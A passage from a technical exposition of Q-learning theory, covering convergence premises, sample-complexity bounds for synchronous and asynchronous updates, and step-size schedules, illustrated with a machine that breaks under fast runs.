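Here W bounds the noise, and μ_max is the frequency of the most common pair. The first term is the noise floor, which is proportional to √α, as in Lee's 2022 bound. The vanishing terms come from treating Q-learning as a switching linear system, in which each update multiplies the vector of errors by a matrix that changes with the Q-table. These terms decay at the slowest exponential rate that any sequence of these matrices allows, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Lee proves that this worst-case rate equals the slowest rate under any single deterministic policy, so it can be computed.

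For the machine, with α = 0.1 and all four pairs equally frequent, the floor in this bound is about 3,040. The corresponding term in the 2022 bound is 7,200. Neither value is informative, because the table's error can't exceed 10. Lee presents the 2026 analysis as a new way of understanding convergence and does not claim that its bounds are tighter in every problem.

Both bounds assume a fixed rule for choosing actions. The 2022 paper explicitly excludes ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and picks a random one with probability ε. Tsitsiklis's theorem allows ε-greedy exploration as long as every state-action pair still receives enough updates.

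A finite sum of squared step sizes is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. For plain averaging with step sizes α_t = 1/√(t + 1), this sum is infinite, but the variance is eventually close to σ²α_t/2 and tends to zero, so the average converges at least in probability.

### A drifting environment

Engineers often accept a noise floor because the environment may change. Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a fast run breaks the machine, using a step size of 1/n at the nth run, so that its estimate is the average of all outcomes. After a million runs, the true probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The theorem still applies with the table at the time of the change as the initial table, since the remaining step sizes have an infinite sum. But it takes nine million further runs to reduce the average error from 0.03 to 0.003.

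With a constant step size of 0.1, the same reduction takes 22 runs. The estimate then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.05, as large as the probability itself.

If the changes never stop, the plain average may not converge. Suppose the probability alternates between 0.02 and 0.05, with each period lasting twice as long as the one before. At the end of each period, about two thirds of the average's weight is on periods with that same probability, so the estimate keeps moving between about 0.03 and 0.04.

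### A hidden state variable

When the agent can't see the state, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a process in which the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and chooses its actions based on the history of those observations. A table with one entry per observation and action leaves out that history.

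Suppose the machine is hot if its last run was fast and cool otherwise, and the agent can tell that the machine works but not whether it is hot. A fast run breaks a cool machine with probability 0.01 and a hot one with probability 0.05. If the agent runs fast 10% of the time during training, few of those runs start hot, and its estimate of the immediate risk tends to about 0.014. If it runs fast half the time, the estimate tends to about 0.03. Both estimates converge, but to averages that depend on how often the agent ran fast in training. If the agent trained with 10% fast runs and then always runs fast, it faces a risk of 0.05 on every run after the first, more than three times its estimate.

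Adding the last action to the state solves the problem here but makes the table larger. If the risk depended on the last ten actions, the agent would need up to 1,024 versions of the working state. The drifting machine also has a hidden variable if its wear depends on its age, but recording the exact age violates another premise. Age only increases, so an agent with one machine sees each age once and updates each state-action pair at most once. The number of states has no limit, and the error for ages the machine has not reached never shrinks. Grouping ages into ranges keeps the table finite but ignores differences in wear within each range. Approximators that generalize across states have their own convergence problems, which a later section covers.

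### Biased samples and extreme costs

The agent may base its choice of pair on past experience, but it must not look at an outcome before deciding whether to use it. This rule can be broken by accident. If half of all breakdowns also destroy the machine's log, half of the breakdowns are missing from the data. The recorded frequency of breakdowns in fast runs is then about 0.0101 instead of 0.02. With more data, the entry for fast converges to 9.17 instead of 8.475, and the minimal cost of running slow converges to 0.0245, about half its true value.

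Infinite variance is a problem when costs have no practical upper limit. Suppose a repair costs more than x with probability x^(−1.4), for every x above 1. The mean cost is 3.5, but the variance is infinite. Step sizes of t^(−0.7) satisfy both conditions on their sums. At time t, a cost more than about t^0.7 above the mean raises an accurate estimate by more than 1, and the probability of such a cost is roughly t^(−0.98). The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so if repairs are independent, such jumps occur infinitely often and the estimate doesn't converge. A plain average, which uses step sizes of 1/t, would still converge by the law of large numbers. The standard theorem assumes finite variance so that the estimate converges under every step-size schedule that satisfies its conditions.

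### Learning without discounting

With γ = 1, discounting no longer makes the error contract. All three classical papers allow γ = 1 if every policy eventually reaches a state where the process ends and all further rewards are zero. The machine meets this condition because it eventually breaks under any policy. The error still contracts because each run leaves the machine working with probability at most 0.995. Without discounting, the value is 100 for always running slow and 50 for always running fast, so the best action changes from fast to slow.

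Tsitsiklis also allows policies that may never end, on three conditions. At least one policy must end with certainty, every policy that might not end must have infinite expected cost from some starting state, and the table must remain bounded. The infinite-cost condition fails for the natural safety problem of finding the smallest probability that the machine ever breaks.

Suppose the agent can also leave the machine idle for a step, without cost or risk. It can avoid a breakdown by idling forever, so the correct value for idling is 0. But if all entries of an undiscounted cost critic start at 0.3, the target for idling is 0 plus the smallest entry, which is 0.3. No target for the other actions is lower, so the entry for idling stays at 0.3 forever. Every number from 0 to 1 solves the Bellman equation for this action. With γ = 0.99, the first target would be 0.297, and repeated updates would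 bring the entry down to 0.

### Checking the premises

An engineer can check some premises by reading the code, because they concern settings that the engineer chooses. Other premises concern the environment or the infinite future, and a finite log can give only partial evidence about them.

| Premise | What it rules out | Can an observer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite table, one entry per pair | Counters that grow without limit, entries shared between states | Yes, from the design |
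| The agent observes the state | Hidden heat, wear or load | Partly: tests can find dependence on the past, but can't exclude every hidden variable |
| Unchanging environment | Ageing, new users, replaced parts | Only for the past, and only for changes large enough to show in the data |
| Fresh samples, chosen before the outcome | Lost or filtered records of failures | Partly, by auditing how the data are collected |
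| Finite reward variance | Costs with very heavy tails | Yes if rewards have a known limit; a finite sample can't settle it |
| γ below 1, or a substitute | Undiscounted problems with several solutions | Yes for γ; a substitute requires knowledge of the environment |
| Infinitely many updates of every pair | Actions that the agent stops trying, states it can't reach again | Not from a log; it may follow from the exploration rule and known facts about the environment |
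| Infinite sum of step sizes for every pair | Steps that shrink too fast | Yes if each pair has its own schedule and receives infinitely many updates; a shared schedule also requires a bound on how rare visits become |
| Finite sum of squared step sizes | Constant step sizes | Yes, from the schedule |

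## How fast the error shrinks when every action can be sampled at will

The number of samples an agent needs is easiest to bound for synchronous Q-learning. In each iteration, a simulator draws one next state for every state-action pair, and the agent updates the whole table. All draws are independent. The agent doesn't have to reach a state to try an action there, so every pair gets the same number of samples, and only sampling noise and bootstrapping slow learning. In the machine example, each iteration uses four samples, one for each pairing of the two actions with the two states, working and broken.

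### The fourth-power bound

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that synchronous Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, γ of at least 1/2, and initial entries between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The run has a planned length T, and every step size lies in the range

1/(1 + c₁(1 − γ)T/log³T) ≤ α_t ≤ 1/(1 + c₂(1 − γ)t/log³T)

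for small constants c₁ ≥ c₂ > 0. For any ε up to 1, if

T ≥ c₃ · log⁴T · log(|S||A|T/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

for a large enough constant c₃, then ‖Q_T − Q*‖∞ ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Treating the condition as an equality and solving for ε gives the error curve:

ε(T, δ) = √( c₃ · log⁴T · log(|S||A|T/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴T) )

Apart from logarithmic factors, the error falls as 1/√T. When |S||A|T is four million, lowering δ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the required number of iterations by only about 1.5. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required number of iterations by 10,000. That number grows only logarithmically with the number of state-action pairs, but each iteration uses |S||A| samples, so the total sample count is proportional to the number of pairs.

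### A simpler proof with a fifth power

A shorter argument proves the same kind of bound with (1 − γ)⁵ in place of (1 − γ)⁴. It starts from the earlier decomposition of the error Δ_t = Q_t − Q*:

Δ_t = (1 − α_t) · Δ_{t−1} + γα_t · P_t(V_{t−1} − V*) + γα_t · (P_t − P)V*

The last term, the fresh noise, contains the fixed true values V* rather than the current estimates. Wainwright (2019) isolates the same term in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* because the noise draws are independent and identically distributed across iterations, whatever the table contains.

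Apply this equation repeatedly over the second half of the run, starting from iteration T/2:

Δ_t = A_t · Δ_{T/2} + γ · Σ β_i · P_i(V_{i−1} − V*) + ξ_t, where ξ_t = γ · Σ β_i · (P_i − P)V*

A_t is the product of the factors 1 − α_j for j from T/2 + 1 to t, and β_i is α_i times the product of the same factors for j from i + 1 to t. The weights A_t and all the β_i add up to 1. The three terms are the error left from the first half, the error that bootstrapping has propagated since then, and the accumulated noise.

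Now take the largest entry of each term. The inherited error is at most 1/(1 − γ), because all entries stay between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The error in V_{i−1} is at most e_{i−1}, the sup-norm error of the table at that time. So

e_t ≤ A_t/(1 − γ) + γ · Σ β_i · e_{i−1} + ‖ξ_t‖∞

Leave out the noise for a moment and let c_t be the sequence that satisfies the rest with equality. It obeys a one-line recursion:

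c_t = (1 − α_t) · c_{t−1} + γα_t · c_{t−1} = (1 − α_t(1 − γ)) · c_{t−1}

The error starts at 1/(1 − γ). Each update removes only a fraction α_t(1 − γ) of it, rather than α_t, because the targets contain most of the same error.

To include the noise, let M be the largest value of ‖ξ_i‖∞ in the second half. Then e_t ≤ c_t + M/(1 − γ) for every t from T/2 onwards. This bound holds at the start. If it holds at all earlier times, then at time t bootstrapping contributes at most γM/(1 − γ) to the noise part and fresh noise contributes at most M, for a total of at most M/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, accumulated noise of 0.01 can therefore cause an error of 0.1.

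It remains to bound M. For a fixed pair, each term of ξ_t averages zero given everything before it, which makes the sum a martingale. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality concerns such sums. If the i-th term never exceeds B_i in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ the sum is at most

√(2 · log(2/δ′) · Σ B_i²)

Here B_i = γβ_i/(1 − γ). The sum of β_i² is at most ᾱ, the largest step size in the second half, because each β_i is at most ᾱ and together they add up to at most 1. Applying the inequality to every pair and every iteration with δ′ = δ/(|S||A|T), and using the union bound, gives

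M ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · √(2ᾱ · log(2|S||A|T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem's step sizes are of order log³T/((1 − γ)T) in the second half. They are large enough to push c_T below 1/((1 − γ)T⁴) in a long run, so the inherited error becomes negligible. What is left is M/(1 − γ), or

e_T ≤ C · √( log³T · log(|S||A|T/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵T) )

Of the five powers of 1/(1 − γ) under the root, two come from the largest possible noise, two from its accumulation through bootstrapping, and one from the step size. A smaller step size would reduce the noise but leave too much of the old error, since T/2 steps can remove that error only if the step size is at least of order 1/((1 − γ)T).

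### What the variance saves

The simpler proof assumes that the noise is as large as possible at every step of the effective horizon, which is not true of any environment. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and n = 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most of order n². That variance is the sum of the contributions from the roughly n steps of the effective horizon. If the steps contribute equally, each has a variance of at most about n and a standard deviation of at most about √n. Over n steps, this noise adds up to an error proportional to n^1.5, whereas the simpler proof allows for n². The error bound therefore shrinks by a factor of √n, and the number of iterations needed to reach a given error shrinks by a factor of n.

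A single step can be much noisier if the others are not. In Wainwright's example, the process moves from a first state to one of two others with equal probability and stays there forever, earning −1 per step in one and 1 in the other. At γ = 0.9, the target in the first state has a standard deviation of 9, but the other two states have no noise, so noise does not accumulate. His bound uses only the largest noise at any one pair, so it still gives a fifth power for this example. He notes that Q-learning does not behave that badly in practice.

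Li and colleagues obtain the fourth power by tracking errors through the transition probabilities, whereas earlier proofs, like the one above, replaced the error at every next state with the largest error in the table. They bound the noise with Freedman's inequality, which is related to Azuma–Hoeffding but uses each term's variance as well as its maximum size.

A more visual argument also gives the fourth power. Suppose we can tilt the next-state probabilities of every state-action pair slightly in the agent's favour, up to a χ² divergence of ρ. The best tilt raises the expected next value by at most √(ρ · Var(V)), and by nearly that much when ρ is small. This increase is therefore proportional to the standard deviation at that pair, just as sampling noise is. With ρ of order ᾱ · log(|S||A|T/δ) and a small extra reward, the tilted problem's optimal Q-function lies above the learned table,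 apart from leftover initial error. A tilt against the agent gives a matching function below it.

These two functions are close to Q*. The tilt changes the distribution of the next state by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ρ per step, which adds up to at most ργ/(1 − γ) over the discounted future. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event in that future changes by at most √(ργ/(2(1 − γ))). Since the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), the tilt changes each Q-value by at most √(ργ/(2(1 − γ)³)). With ρ of order 1/((1 − γ)T), up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order 1/((1 − γ)²√T), so the T needed for a given error grows as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ).

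### A problem on which Q-learning is this slow

Li and colleagues also prove that a tighter analysis could not lower the fourth power. They construct an environment similar to the machine, with four states and at most two actions per state. The first state is a working machine with two identical actions. Each earns 1 and keeps the machine working with probability p = (4γ − 1)/(3γ). At γ = 0.9, the machine breaks with probability 0.037 per step and the state has a value of 7.5. The second state is the same machine with only one action, the third is a machine that never breaks, and the fourth is a broken machine.

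Suppose γ is at least 3/4, the table starts at zero, T is at least of order 1/(1 − γ)², and the step size is either constant or equal to 1/(1 + c(1 − γ)t) for some c > 0. Then, for some constant c′ > 0,

max over s of E[ (V_T(s) − V*(s))² ] ≥ c′/((1 − γ)⁴ · T · log²T)

For a constant step size α, the proof has three cases. If α is below about 4/((1 − γ)T), a fixed fraction of the initial error remains after T iterations. If α is above 1/((1 − γ)²T), noise alone causes an error this large, even in the state with one action. For α in between, the error comes from the state with two identical actions. The larger of two noisy estimates is too high on average, and bootstrapping multiplies this bias by about 1/(1 − γ). Error left over from starting the table at zero could in principle cancel the bias, but it would then also appear in the value of the machine that never breaks, where there is no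 noise to mask it.

The result bounds the mean square of the error. A rare but very large error could make the mean square large, so the result does not strictly imply that a high-probability bound needs the fourth power at every ε and δ. The result also covers only two families of step sizes.

Before this proof, simulations had suggested that the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Wainwright ran Q-learning on a similar problem with five states, for values of γ from 0.60 to 0.90. In each case he averaged the error over 1,000 runs of a million steps and recorded how many steps it took to fall below e⁻², about 0.135. The estimated exponent was 4.03 with one type of step size and 4.07 with another, and neither differed significantly from 4.

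When each state has only one action, there is no maximum to take, and Li and colleagues prove that a number of iterations scaling with the third power of 1/(1 − γ) is enough. This case includes any critic that evaluates a fixed policy. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee for such a critic requires about 100 times fewer iterations than the guarantee for a critic that learns Q*.

### Methods that need fewer samples

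The third power is also possible with several actions, but not for plain Q-learning. A model-based method uses the samples to estimate the transition probabilities and then computes the optimal Q-function of the estimated environment. It needs on the order of |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. For the machine, the model consists mainly of two breakdown frequencies. If running fast were the only action and broke the machine in a fraction q of N trials, the estimate would be

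Q(fast) = 1/(0.1 + 0.9q)

The sampling error in q gives this estimate a standard deviation of about 9/√N.

Variance-reduced Q-learning reaches the same rate without storing a model. It keeps a reference table and estimates the Bellman operator's output for that table from a large batch of samples. It then uses new samples only to estimate the difference between the operator's outputs for the current table and the reference. This estimate is less noisy when the two tables are closer. The algorithm periodically replaces the reference with the current table.

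*Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) shows that this method needs fewer samples on easier problems. Let H be the difference between the highest and lowest optimal state values. The leading term in the number of samples per pair is then of order H/((1 − γ)²ε²), and the paper proves a matching lower bound. Since H is at most 1/(1 − γ), the leading term in the worst case is again of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

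The machine is close to that worst case. Its value is 8.475 while it works and 0 once it has broken, so H is 8.475 out of a possible 10. If a mechanic always repaired it within one step, and it earned no reward during that step, the values would be about 9.82 working and 8.84 broken. H would fall to 0.98 and the leading term to less than an eighth of its former size, so permanent failures make the values harder to learn as well as lower.

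If the starting state also soon stops affecting which states the agent visits, whatever policy it follows, Wang and colleagues find that the agent can learn Q* up to an unknown constant added to all entries, with an error bound whose leading term does not depend on γ. This is enough to rank actions but not to enforce a cost limit, which requires knowing the constant.

### Slow and fast step-size schedules

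The step size 1/t satisfies the classical conditions for convergence, but it is a poor choice for Q-learning. Without any noise, the recursion for c_t gives

(1 − (1 − γ)/1) · (1 − (1 − γ)/2) · … · (1 − (1 − γ)/t) ≈ t^(−(1−γ))

At γ = 0.9 the error bound falls as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as many steps. At γ = 0.99 it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many. Li and colleagues list a 2003 bound by Even-Dar and Mansour for this schedule that contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)).

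With steps of 1/t, each entry is the plain average of all its targets so far. The early targets, which come from an inaccurate table, therefore always count as much as later ones. Equal weighting would be ideal if the targets differed only by noise.

To remove the initial error faster, the step size should shrink more slowly, in proportion to the horizon. Wainwright analyses the rescaled schedule α_t = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), which is also the rate at which the contribution of the initial error falls. Suppose both of the machine's entries start at zero and every update uses the exact average target. The entry for fast is still about 1.53 too low after a million iterations with steps of 1/t, but about 0.04 too low after a thousand with rescaled steps.

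With noise, his bound on the expected error after k iterations is

e₀/(1 + (1 − γ)k) + (C/(1 − γ)) · [ σ · √log(2|S||A|)/√(1 + (1 − γ)k) + a term of order 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), up to logarithms ]

where e₀ is the initial error and σ is the largest standard deviation of any pair's target when the next state's value is exact. For small ε, the required number of iterations is of order σ²/((1 − γ)³ε²), up to logarithms. This is the fifth power in the worst case, where σ is of order 1/(1 − γ), and much less when the targets are not very noisy.

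Step sizes of the form 1/t^ω, with ω between 0 and 1, remove the initial error even faster but leave more noise, and the error then falls only as t^(−ω/2). At ω = 0.8, which gives the best worst-case dependence on the horizon, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many iterations instead of 4.

### Runs with a planned length

In the fourth-power theorem, the step sizes depend on T, the planned length of the run. With the constant schedule at the lower end of the permitted range, and c₁ = 1 for illustration, the machine's step size is about 0.026 for a run of a million iterations and about 0.0006 for a run of 100 million. If the engineer plans the shorter run and then lets it continue, the step size stays at 0.026. If fast were the only action, the entry would then keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.35, almost as large as the gap between fast and slow.

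The decreasing schedule at the upper end also depends on T, through log³T. If the engineer keeps using it after iteration T, the error still tends to zero, because the step sizes satisfy the classical conditions, but the theorem bounds the table's error only at iteration T. So each point on the curve ε(T, δ) belongs to a separate run, as with the constant step sizes.

One of two ways to get a bound for a single run that never stops is to use Wainwright's schedule, which does not depend on T. He notes that, up to constants, his bound also holds with probability at least 1 − δ after k iterations if log(|S||A|k/δ) replaces its logarithms. Since neither k nor δ affects the step sizes, a union bound over time turns this into an anytime bound. The drawback is the fifth power in the worst case.

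The other way is to chain planned runs together. The engineer starts with a run of 1,000 iterations and doubles the length each time, starting each new run from the table the last one produced. If the k-th run has tolerance 6δ/(π²k²), all the final tables meet their bounds with probability at least 1 − δ. An agent that always uses the latest finished table then has an error bound that holds at all times and tends to zero. This method keeps the fourth power, and because the lengths double, all the earlier runs together use fewer samples than the latest one.

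### Reward and cost gaps of the machine

If every entry is off by less than half the gap between two actions, the table ranks them correctly. For the machine, half the gap is 0.193 for reward and 0.0072 for minimal cost. The theorem covers both, because minimising a cost c between 0 and 1 is the same as maximising the reward 1 − c, and randomness in the cost adds only bounded noise.

At γ = 0.9, the leading factor 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) is 10⁴/ε², or about 3 × 10⁵ for reward and 2 × 10⁸ for cost. The cost value is more than 700 times the reward value. These figures show how the bound scales, not how long training takes. With c₃ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full condition would require about seven trillion iterations for the reward gap alone.

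The ratio is misleading too, because the theorem allows for the same worst-case noise in both critics. If σ is instead the standard deviation of the machine's own targets (1.07 for reward, at most 0.134 for cost), the leading term of Wainwright's bound gives a ratio of about 11, as found earlier for single runs. The last row of the table gives the number of trials after which the standard deviation of the model-based estimate equals half the gap, for the reward of always running fast and the cost of always running slow.

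| | Half the reward gap | Half the cost gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 270,000 | 190 million | 720 |
| σ²/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 31,000 | 350,000 | 11 |
| Trials of one action, model-based | 2,200 | 8,000 | 3.7 |

Plain Q-learning can come close to the last row on this problem. With fast as the only action and the rescaled step size 1/(1 + 0.1t), the entry's standard deviation after many iterations is about 9.2/√t, which falls to half the reward gap after about 2,300 iterations. The fourth power arises when two actions are so close in value that noise keeps changing which one looks better. The machine's actions differ enough in value that this stops once the estimates are reasonably accurate.

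## How fast the error shrinks along a single stream of experience

In asynchronous Q-learning, an agent learns from its own experience and updates only the entry for the state-action pair it has just visited. Its next sample starts from the state it reached, so it can't sample every pair on demand. Learning takes longer than it would with on-demand samples because some pairs come up rarely and a stream that starts among unusual states may take a long time to leave them.

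### The rarest pair and the mixing time

Suppose the agent explores with a fixed policy, and the frequencies of the state-action pairs settle at long-run values μ(s, a) wherever the stream starts. Two numbers then describe the stream. Chen and colleagues define them in their monograph as

μ_min = min over (s, a) of μ(s, a)

t_mix = the smallest t for which max over (s, a) of TV(P^t(· | s, a), μ) ≤ 1/4

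Here P^t(· | s, a) is the distribution of the state-action pair the agent reaches t steps after starting from (s, a). TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. After t_mix steps, the probability of any event is therefore within 0.25 of its long-run value, wherever the agent started.

Suppose a mechanic repairs the broken machine with probability 0.01 per step, and the agent always picks fast or slow with equal probability. A working machine then breaks with probability 0.0125 per step. In the long run, the machine works 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0125) ≈ 44% of the time, and μ_min is half that, about 0.22. Each step multiplies the distance from the long-run frequencies by 0.9775, which gives a mixing time of 36 steps. If the mechanic always repaired the machine in one step, the mixing time would be 1.

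### Bounds on the number of samples

Qu and Wierman (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, assume that every state-action pair has at least probability σ of being updated next, whatever happened up to τ steps ago. Any stream that mixes satisfies this with σ = μ_min/2 and τ = t_mix · ⌈log₂(2/μ_min)⌉. The distance between the pairs' probabilities and their long-run frequencies at least halves with each further mixing time, so after τ steps it is at most μ_min/2. Since every long-run frequency is at least μ_min, every pair's probability is then at least μ_min/2.

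Their step sizes are h/(t + t₀), with h ≥ 2/(σ(1 − γ)) and t₀ at least as large as both 4h and τ. For fixed rewards between 0 and 1 and a table that starts at zero, their general theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

e_T ≤ (36/(1 − γ)²) · √( ((τ + 1)h/σ) · log(2(τ + 1)T²|S||A|/δ)/(T + t₀) ) + a term of order 1/(T + t₀)

Like Wainwright's, these step sizes depend on neither T nor δ, so the bound can be extended to cover all times in a single run.

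Step sizes of 1/t are even less suitable here than in the synchronous case, because a rarely visited pair receives few updates. If an agent visits a pair in a fraction μ of all steps, the initial error in its entry shrinks roughly as t^(−μh(1−γ)), so h has to grow with 1/μ too. With h = 1, μ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, halving this error requires multiplying the number of steps by about a million, compared with about a thousand in the synchronous case.

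Solving Qu and Wierman's bound for the number of samples gives t_mix/(μ_min²(1 − γ)⁵ε²), up to logarithmic factors. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) removed one factor of 1/μ_min and moved the mixing time into a separate term that doesn't depend on the accuracy ε. A year later, the paper by Li and colleagues that settled the synchronous case also reduced the power of 1/(1 − γ) from five to four for single streams.

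Chen and colleagues restate this last result for γ ≥ 1/2, ε ≤ 1, initial entries between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and a constant step size c₁log³T/((1 − γ)Tμ_min). With probability at least 1 − δ, the sup-norm error after T steps is at most ε if

T ≥ (c₂ · log²(|S||A|T/δ)/μ_min) · max{ log³T/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), t_mix/(1 − γ) }

Up to logarithms, the number of samples is therefore

1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ))

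The first part, the accuracy term, is the synchronous sample count with 1/μ_min in place of the number of pairs, |S||A|. If the agent visits all pairs equally often, 1/μ_min equals |S||A|. Otherwise it is larger, because the agent collects more samples than it needs of the other pairs while waiting for the rarest one. Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for Q-learning, so a better proof can't remove this term.

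The second part, the start-up term, depends on ε only through logarithms. For the machine's reward gap, where ε is 0.193, this term exceeds the accuracy term only if the mixing time is longer than about 27,000 steps, so it is negligible with a mixing time of 36 steps.

### Why slow mixing matters only at the start

Successive samples in a stream depend on each other, but this dependence affects only which entry the agent updates. Once the agent takes an action in a state, the next state is a fresh draw from that state-action pair's distribution, however the agent got there. The sampling noise in the target still averages zero given everything that happened before, as it does with a simulator, so a slowly mixing stream does not necessarily need more samples at every level of accuracy.

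The agent only needs to visit the pairs in roughly their long-run proportions. Chen and colleagues divide the run into windows of about t_mix/μ_min steps, up to logarithmic factors. In each window, with high probability, the agent visits every pair at least about t_mix times, so the window reduces the error at least as much as about t_mix synchronous iterations would. Because of bootstrapping, one window may remove only about a fraction 1 − γ of the old error, so the run must contain at least about 1/(1 − γ) windows. This minimum length is the start-up term.

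The error can be bounded even when the stream doesn't mix. Suppose the state also records whether the machine is on its day or night shift, and the shifts alternate at every step. The starting shift then determines every later shift, so the mixing time is infinite. But if the engineer replaces each broken machine at once and the agent picks its actions at random, it has a better than even chance of trying both actions on both shifts within six steps. The cover time t_cover is the number of steps within which the agent, from any start, has a chance of at least 1/2 of visiting every pair. The 2020 paper by Li and colleagues also gives a bound that uses the cover time, t_cover/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), up to logarithms.

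Setting the constant step size in the sharper theorem requires knowing μ_min and the length of the run. The 2020 paper avoids this with a step size based on the observed frequency of the rarest pair. The agent starts by estimating this frequency as 1/(|S||A|) and revises the estimate only when the observed frequency differs from it by a factor of three or more. The step size falls in jumps, roughly in proportion to log t/t, and the guarantee covers the table saved at the latest jump. The guarantee depends on the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ), but the agent does not need to know μ_min or t_mix.

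### The machine with restarts

Now suppose the engineer replaces each broken machine immediately and fixes the value of a broken machine at zero, its true value. The agent then has to learn only the entries for fast and slow, whose true values are unchanged. The theorems assume an uninterrupted stream, but a replacement changes only which entry the agent updates next, so the same argument applies. Because the agent always faces a working machine, the mixing time is 1 and μ_min is the probability of the less common action.

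If the agent runs fast 1% of the time instead of half the time, μ_min falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the accuracy term becomes 50 times as large. At ε = 0.193, the term rises from about 540,000 to 27 million.

| Bound | Samples, up to logarithms | Increase when fast runs fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and Wierman | t_mix/(μ_min²(1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 2,500 times |
| Li and colleagues, 2020, with mixing time | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)) | 50 times |
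| Li and colleagues, 2020, with cover time | t_cover/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 69 times |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)) | 50 times |

Counting updates also gives a factor of about 50, without any theorem. As found earlier, the entry for fast needs roughly 2,300 updates before its standard deviation falls to half the reward gap. That takes about 4,600 steps if half the runs are fast and 230,000 if 1% are. The agent that runs fast 1% of the time has fewer breakdowns per step, but it breaks about 1,200 machines while collecting these samples, compared with about 58 for the other agent.

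The theorems again match the scaling much better than they match the actual numbers. When half the runs are fast, the bound with Qu and Wierman's explicit constants guarantees an error below 0.1 at δ = 0.05 only after about 14 trillion steps.

### The machine without restarts

Without a mechanic or replacements, the broken state is absorbing, which means the agent can never leave it. If the agent picks its actions at random, the machine works for 80 steps on average before it breaks down. After the breakdown, the agent updates only the entries for the broken machine, so those for the working machine never change again.

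This problem does not show up in the mixing time. If the probability of repair falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 per step, the mixing time rises only from 36 to about 110 steps, and it stays at about 110 when there are no repairs. In that case the stream still settles, but all its long-run weight is on the broken machine. Over the same changes, μ_min falls from 0.22 to 0.004 and then to zero. At zero, both terms of the bound are infinite, because the agent no longer visits every pair infinitely often.

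A cost critic can even rank the two actions in the wrong order. Suppose its table starts at zero, the step size is 0.1 and a failure costs 1. Every target before the breakdown is zero. The breakdown has a target of 1 and raises the entry for the action that caused it to 0.1. The other action's entry stays at zero forever, so the critic rates that action as risk-free. In 20% of runs, slow is the action that breaks the machine, and the critic then ranks fast as safer.

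An engineer can make the bound's premise hold again with restarts or a simulator. The bound then applies to an agent that has seen many machines break, and getting that experience may be impossible where a failure is permanent and costly.

### Agents that change their policy as they learn

These bounds all assume an exploring policy fixed in advance, so they apply to an agent that explores at random during training and uses its table only afterwards. An agent that already acts on its table during training chooses slow less often as its estimate for fast improves. The long-run frequencies then change with the table, and no single μ_min applies to the whole run.

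One solution is to assume a lower limit on exploration. In *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games*, Zhang, Chen and Di (2024) study an agent in a large population. They assume that, whatever the current table, the stream mixes at a uniform rate and every pair's frequency exceeds a common positive number. They call this a standard assumption for online methods. An agent that always chooses randomly 10% of the time can satisfy it, but never stops taking inferior actions. If the agent's exploration declines to zero, the common lower limit disappears.

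*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) does without this limit. Averaged over the long-run frequencies, an asynchronous update moves each entry towards its target in proportion to how often the agent visits its state-action pair. With a step size of 1, this averaged update shrinks errors by a factor of 1 − μ_min(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.95 for μ_min = 0.5 and 0.999 for μ_min = 0.01. As exploration declines, the factor approaches 1, so errors shrink more slowly.

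Their general theorem uses step sizes proportional to 1/(n + n₀)^(1−u) at step n and describes the changing stream with three exponents:

- κ₁ says how fast the contraction weakens: the gap between the factor and 1 shrinks no faster than n^(−κ₁).
- κ₂ says how fast the exploration schedule alone changes the stream: the change from one step to the next is at most of order n^(κ₂−1).
- κ₃ says how sensitive the agent's behaviour becomes to small changes in its table: the sensitivity grows no faster than n^(κ₃), up to a logarithm.

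If the steps are small enough and the exponents satisfy some further conditions, then with probability at least 1 − π²|S||A|δ/6, for all n at once,

e_n ≤ √(log(n²/δ)/n) · n^(2κ₁ + max(u + κ₃, κ₂)), up to constants and logarithms

When all the exponents are zero, the error falls as 1/√n, as it does for a fixed policy. The agent must also be able to keep returning to every state-action pair under every policy it may use, which excludes the machine without restarts.

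### The role of the temperature

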